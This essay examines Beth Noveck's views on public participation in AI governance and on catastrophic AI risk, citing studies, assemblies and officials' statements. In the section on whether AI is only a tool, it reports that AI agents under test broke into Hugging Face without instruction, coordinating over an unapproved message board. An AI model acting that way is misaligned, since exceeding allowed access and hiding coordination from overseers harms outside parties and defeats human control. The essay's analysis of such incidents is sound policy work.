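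1. AI companies use their chatbots to consult people around the world, and AI models turn the answers into a draft set of principles within months.
2. People discuss the draft with one another online, with AI as a moderator, and correct it.
3. Local and national assemblies take up the main issues, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly approves, changes or replaces the earlier text.

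Landemore concedes that the first stage would have "limited legitimacy", because the people who answered might not represent humanity. Even the final text would not be legally binding. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments can violate, but with some damage to their reputation.

Noveck replies that Congress needs several kinds of consultation and should hear from "both representative and non-representative groups". This is convincing for gathering facts. A committee that wants to know how a clause would affect rural clinics should ask the people who run them, and a random sample would include very few of those people. Brazil's Senate similarly notifies people who have taken part in hearings on related subjects, which raises participation three- or fourfold. Noveck and colleagues admit that some groups may still be overrepresented among the questions.

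The reply is weaker when the public sets priorities. Whether surveillance matters more than unemployment is partly a question of values, and the answer may depend heavily on who takes part. Landemore's assemblies are better suited to that question because their members resemble the population and have to defend their views to one another. But they are slow and expensive, and they can be ignored too. Noveck told the subcommittee that Singapore had held a handful of 50-person assemblies before abandoning them. An open call for evidence followed by an assembly would combine both approaches, though she does not propose this in her testimony.

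### Summaries can lose minority views

In December 2025 Noveck's main concern about AI summaries was hallucination, when a model produces a plausible but false statement. She thought the risk fell dramatically if the model used only what people had submitted and linked each point to the original comments, and if staff checked its work. St. Louis followed part of this approach when it asked residents how to spend a $250 million legal settlement. Its software grouped more than 1,000 ideas, linked each finding to residents' comments and showed where demographic groups disagreed.

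Links help staff catch false statements in a summary, because they can click through and find that nobody said them. They are much less useful for finding omissions, because a summary that leaves out an unusual concern has no link to it, and everything else in the summary may be accurate. Noveck asked for summaries to include outlying views, but her testimony does not explain how staff would know that one was missing.

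She took up this problem in her Reboot Democracy essay "Democracy's Compression Problem", arguing that AI has made it so cheap for governments to listen that their main obstacle is now knowing how to do it well. Two of her five standards bear directly on omissions: a summary should preserve disagreement, and the people it represents should be able to challenge it. A resident whose concern is missing could then object, as long as the government publishes the summary before it decides. Staff could also read a random sample of the original comments. If one in a hundred comments raised the same neglected problem, a sample of 300 would contain about three of them.

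The evidence on how well AI handles minority views is mixed. Noveck and colleagues cite a Google DeepMind experiment with more than 5,000 participants, who found AI-written statements of common ground clearer and more representative than those written by human mediators. The system also included minority opinions well. Landemore cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 leading models with surveys of people in 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's and tended to understate the world's moral diversity. A model might therefore reconcile the views of a small group well but still misrepresent a large and varied population.

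Pairwise ranking avoids errors in summarising text, but it can hide minority views in another way. In the invented example, street lights came first even though Maya would nearly always choose buses. Similarly, a danger that only New Jersey's truck drivers took seriously would have scored low among 2,200 workers from every kind of job. Separate rankings by occupation could reveal it, but the Task Force's report to the governor includes only a single ranking for all workers.

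## How does she answer those who put catastrophic risk first?

Some AI researchers think governments should deal first with catastrophic risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills enormous numbers of people or permanently escapes human control. Noveck objects that this takes up attention governments should give to other things, though she doesn't argue in her remarks on the subject that such a catastrophe is impossible. What she wants governments to focus on instead has changed since 2023.

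### Biden's order and Boston's alternative

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and Noveck replied the next day on the GovLab's blog with *Are we focusing too much on the risks of AI* (2023). The 111-page order dealt with, among other things, companies' safety tests, the danger of unemployment, and the use of AI to make weapons and biological hazards. Noveck liked much of it and acknowledged that it mentioned productivity and personal tutoring. But she found most of it cautionary and feared that the government would neglect what AI could do for the public.

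She was also disappointed that the order did not tell anyone to study how AI might strengthen democracy, or how to reduce its risks to democracy. She gave two examples of what the order had missed. Cambridge, Massachusetts, used software from a group called Cortico to learn what residents wanted in their next city manager. In Helsinki, residents and officials used an image generator to design car-free streets together and vote on the designs. In both cities AI helped residents take part in local decisions, but the essay does not call for the public to take part in AI policy, which might have meant asking people how cautious the government should be.

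Noveck preferred Boston's policy of "responsible experimentation", which she called the first of its kind in the country. In its guidelines, the city encouraged employees to try generative AI and find out what it could do. It also told them to check the results, disclose their use of AI and keep private information out of their prompts. The reasoning is that people learn to judge a tool by using it. In a later post, Noveck (2025) quoted Boston's chief information officer, Santi Garces, as saying that expertise comes from experience and experience from experimentation.

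This works well when mistakes do little harm. An employee who gets a bad draft of a letter can throw it away and learn something from it. But it is no guide for a company that needs to know whether its model could help someone make a pathogen, and Biden's order had to cover both situations. Noveck also made the order sound stricter than it was. She quoted its instruction that agencies limit access to particular AI services where a risk assessment justified it, but the preceding sentence discouraged them from banning generative AI in general.

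### Her position in 2026

By June 2026 Noveck was objecting to talk of an AI apocalypse and to claims that AI would solve every problem and help America beat China. In the podcast with West, she called both "wrongheaded distractions" from repairing institutions. She complained that enthusiasm about the race with China had become a reason not to discuss regulation at all.

She had said some of this on social media in October 2025, when she shared an essay on superintelligence by her colleague Dane Gambrell with the words "AI doomerism misleads". A few days later she wrote that people don't need to fear AI but do need to learn to use it wisely. The detailed case against superintelligence is in Gambrell's essay rather than her posts.

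Noveck mostly fears that a focus on catastrophic risk will make governments miss a chance to work better. The more common complaint about talk of extinction is that it hides harms AI already does, such as biased decisions. She worries about those harms too, but in 2023 she counted the order's attention to unemployment as part of its excessive caution.

Sometimes she makes a weaker claim. In the podcast she warns about what happens if people talk "only" about the end of humanity, and hardly anyone would disagree with that. Her stronger position rests on four claims:

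- Attention to catastrophe crowds out present problems.
- AI companies promote warnings of danger as a distraction.
- AI is a tool, and harm comes from human choices.
- The safety of AI models is only a small part of what matters.

### Do warnings of catastrophe crowd out present problems?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the more common version of the first claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Everyone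 then rated various risks and benefits of AI.

The headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on how people saw immediate harms was less consistent:

| Rating of immediate harms | Effect in the first test | Effect in the June repeat |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
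| Size of the impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |

A negative number means that people took immediate harms less seriously after reading about extinction, as the crowding-out claim predicts. The only one in the table is the fall of 0.42, which narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. It did not recur in the larger June experiment. After the same correction, only the rise of 0.18 was significant. People in the June experiment also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

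So the experiments give little reason to think that reading about extinction makes people forget about deepfakes or job losses. They are much weaker evidence about legislators, because a survey respondent can worry about several risks at once, while a committee that holds a hearing on one subject has less time for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly notes that the result doesn't settle what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

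The experiments also predate the surge in public attention to AI risk in September 2026, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*. The effect of a few headlines in 2024 may be a poor guide to the effect of weeks of coverage. The reported results also don't show whether talk of extinction reduces interest in using AI to improve government, the loss that concerns Noveck most.

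Legislators' actions offer her little support. Noveck told West that 49 states have some kind of rule against deepfakes. In January 2026 a New York Senate committee held a public hearing on AI in "consequential or high-risk contexts". The contents of Gonzalez (2026), *Hearing Report*, list panels of labour, industry, academic, advocacy and community representatives. Nobody can know what these legislators would have done if they had never heard of extinction risk, but present harms are clearly still on their agendas. Noveck could fairly reply that a law against deepfakes doesn't help a city use AI well.

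In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. They argue that extinction warnings have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises when messages deal with closer harms, such as job losses and damage to mental health. This supports Noveck's practical instinct, since a government that wants people to take part should probably ask about something they recognise. But it counts against the claim that extinction warnings crowd out other concerns, because warnings that don't hold people's attention can't distract them much.

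### Do companies promote the warnings?

Noveck told Route Fifty that warnings about AI often come from the people who make it, and that they distract from more urgent issues. Her suspicion is reasonable, because a company that calls its product dangerous also makes it sound powerful, and a legislator busy with future systems may neglect current ones.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, finds gaps in this reasoning. One version of the argument holds that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, which draws attention away from existing harms. The paper suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry. It adds that companies show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands. It accepts that executives who resist regulation while advocating self-regulation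 could distract from present harms, which is probably the best evidence for Noveck's view.

Many warnings, however, come from people who are outside the companies or leaving them. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, has focused on its risks since ChatGPT appeared. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) urged researchers to quit and accused the chief executives of talking about the danger without doing enough about it. The same month, he and Geoffrey Hinton joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international regulator, according to Nichols (2026) in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*.

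In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that important staff who stayed at the company publicly endorsed the warning. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety.

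People who put catastrophic risk first can have interests too. Bengio runs a non-profit, LawZero, to which Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million, and he would like researchers to join organisations like it. But his interests differ from those of the companies, which he wants to slow down.

Noveck said "often", so she can accept that some warnings are independent. But if she does, she can no longer infer much from the companies' motives about whether the danger is real. Bengio distrusts the chief executives at least as much as she does, and he concludes that governments should take catastrophe more seriously.

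### Is AI only a tool?

Noveck also told Route Fifty that AI was like a "next generation calculator" and less autonomous than people are led to believe. A month later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor to OpenAI's offices to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the break-in over several days, using a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved.

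Anirudh Dinesh disputed the popular account of the incident in *The Halitosis of Our Times*, an essay published in September 2026 on Reboot Democracy, the blog Noveck edits. He blamed a chain of bad human decisions. OpenAI had deliberately turned off safeguards that would have detected the intrusion, and someone had accidentally exposed login details in a public dataset. Dinesh also criticised OpenAI for "translating" the agents' clipped messages into first-person speech, which made the agents sound like characters in a novel. He compared AI companies to the makers of Listerine, who sold mouthwash in the 1920s by giving bad breath a frightening medical name. In his view, the systems have no agency, and the risks come from human actions and poor governance. This view resembles what Noveck had told Route Fifty.

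Dinesh is right that OpenAI was responsible, and right to distrust the translations. But the human mistakes mainly explain why the break-in was possible, not why the software attacked Hugging Face without being told to, or why many copies of it worked together. A farmer who leaves a gate open is to blame when the bull gets out, but he also has to know that bulls, unlike tractors, wander. Governments can take such behaviour into account without deciding whether AI has a mind. Dinesh's own comparison allows for this, since he points out that bad breath was real.

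Calling AI a tool also doesn't address a large part of catastrophic risk. A nuclear weapon is a tool, and it does nothing until a person decides to use it. The passages on weapons in Biden's order were about people misusing AI. Even if a government attributes all harm to human choices, it still has to decide which choices to prevent.

Noveck is more careful in the podcast with West, where she mentions "agents that will actually take decisions for us" and wants governments to monitor them closely when they affect benefits or prison sentences. This is hard to reconcile with her statement that AI does nothing by itself. She may mean that people remain responsible for whatever they allow software to do, which is much easier to defend.

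### Is model safety only a fraction of the problem?

When Route Fifty asked whether governments were up to the task, Noveck said the safety of models was "just a fraction" of the issues. As one example, she said only 40 percent of American children read at grade level and wondered why the country wasn't racing to give every child an AI reading tutor. Her proposals for procurement and public-purpose AI come from the same concern.

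She is right that a safety test leaves most policy questions unanswered. A school district can't use one to decide whether to buy a reading tutor, or to find out whether the supplier will show advertisements to the children. But the number of issues is a poor guide to their relative importance, and the few that a safety test does address may be critical.

Many of her own projects also depend on safe models. She expects governments to build public tools on commercial models, so a fault in one model could affect every tool that uses it. Some failures hurt outsiders whom no procurement contract protects, as the break-in at Hugging Face did.

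### Could the public help decide about catastrophic risk?

People who worry about catastrophe can also want more public participation. In an October 2025 post, Bengio (2025) wrote that safe progress required both technical guardrails and "a much stronger say" for the public. It is harder to say whether members of the public could contribute much on such a technical subject.

The US Public Assembly on High Risk Artificial Intelligence offers some evidence. Zhang (2024), in *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*, describes how researchers chose 40 Americans at random from 21 states and brought them together by video over eight days in October 2023. Eight computer scientists and ethicists explained how AI systems work and how the law treats them. The members weighed benefits against risks, recognising, for example, that face recognition could help public safety but also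 threaten privacy and misidentify people by race or gender. They placed more responsibility on developers and on the organisations that use AI than on individual users. Most wanted government agencies and courts, rather than developers, to decide who was accountable for a harm.

By the end, nearly all the members felt able to tell someone what AI is and does, though that is a modest standard and they were judging themselves. More importantly, the assembly discussed "high risk" systems used in administration, health care, search and face recognition, according to Brookings, which hosted the launch of the results. These were not catastrophic risks. The assembly shows that a small group of ordinary people can learn about a technical subject and reason about who should answer for it. They might have done the same with catastrophic risk, but they would have needed to hear from experts who disagree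 sharply about how likely it is. A university team ran the assembly, and no government decision depended on the results, so it also lacked the route into a decision that Noveck asks for.

Other exercises have left the same gap. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* brought together 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado in October 2025 to discuss a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization Alignment Assembly Report* (2023) did ask Americans to rank the risks of AI. It found that they wanted regulation and cared more about good governance than about any specific risk. If that is still true, many people may not think they have to choose between preventing catastrophe and fixing institutions.

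Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, apply public participation directly to catastrophic risk. They note that in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development, but argue that no company or country will slow down unless it trusts its rivals to do the same. That trust would require inspectors who can check each company's work and a witness whom all sides believe. They want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both companies and governments. The proposal depends on Washington and Beijing trusting such an assembly, which is very uncertain.

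An assembly would still be the wrong body for some decisions. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies are good at judging how much risk a society should accept and at reviewing afterwards whether officials acted properly. They are poorly suited to working out what went wrong in a technical incident, because the work is specialised and some of the information may be dangerous to share. They are also too slow in an emergency, since an attack like the one on Hugging Face can be over in days. Xiyue proposes that an assembly set limits on emergency powers in advance, so that officials can act quickly within them.

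Noveck's older idea that the public can supply facts could help with the technical work. After a break-in, an agency could ask outside security specialists and affected companies a narrow question, such as whether they had seen similar activity on their own systems. Officials could check the answers, as patent examiners did with prior art.

Secrecy is a harder obstacle, because people cannot judge a company's conduct without knowing what it did. In their letter, the 400 scientists call for companies to make AI breaches public. METR wants independent investigators to establish which models took part in an incident, which safeguards were on and whether the agents deceived anyone. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains that a full investigation could take months. A narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner. Noveck's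 demand for more public insight into AI companies fits well with both proposals.

Bengio writes that no risk of catastrophe is acceptable, but his technical knowledge doesn't settle how much risk to accept. Another person might accept a very small risk in return for cures for common diseases. Experts can estimate the danger, often badly, but they have no special authority to decide whether the benefits justify it. The public therefore has a strong claim to take part in that decision, and Noveck overlooks this argument when she treats talk of catastrophe as a distraction.
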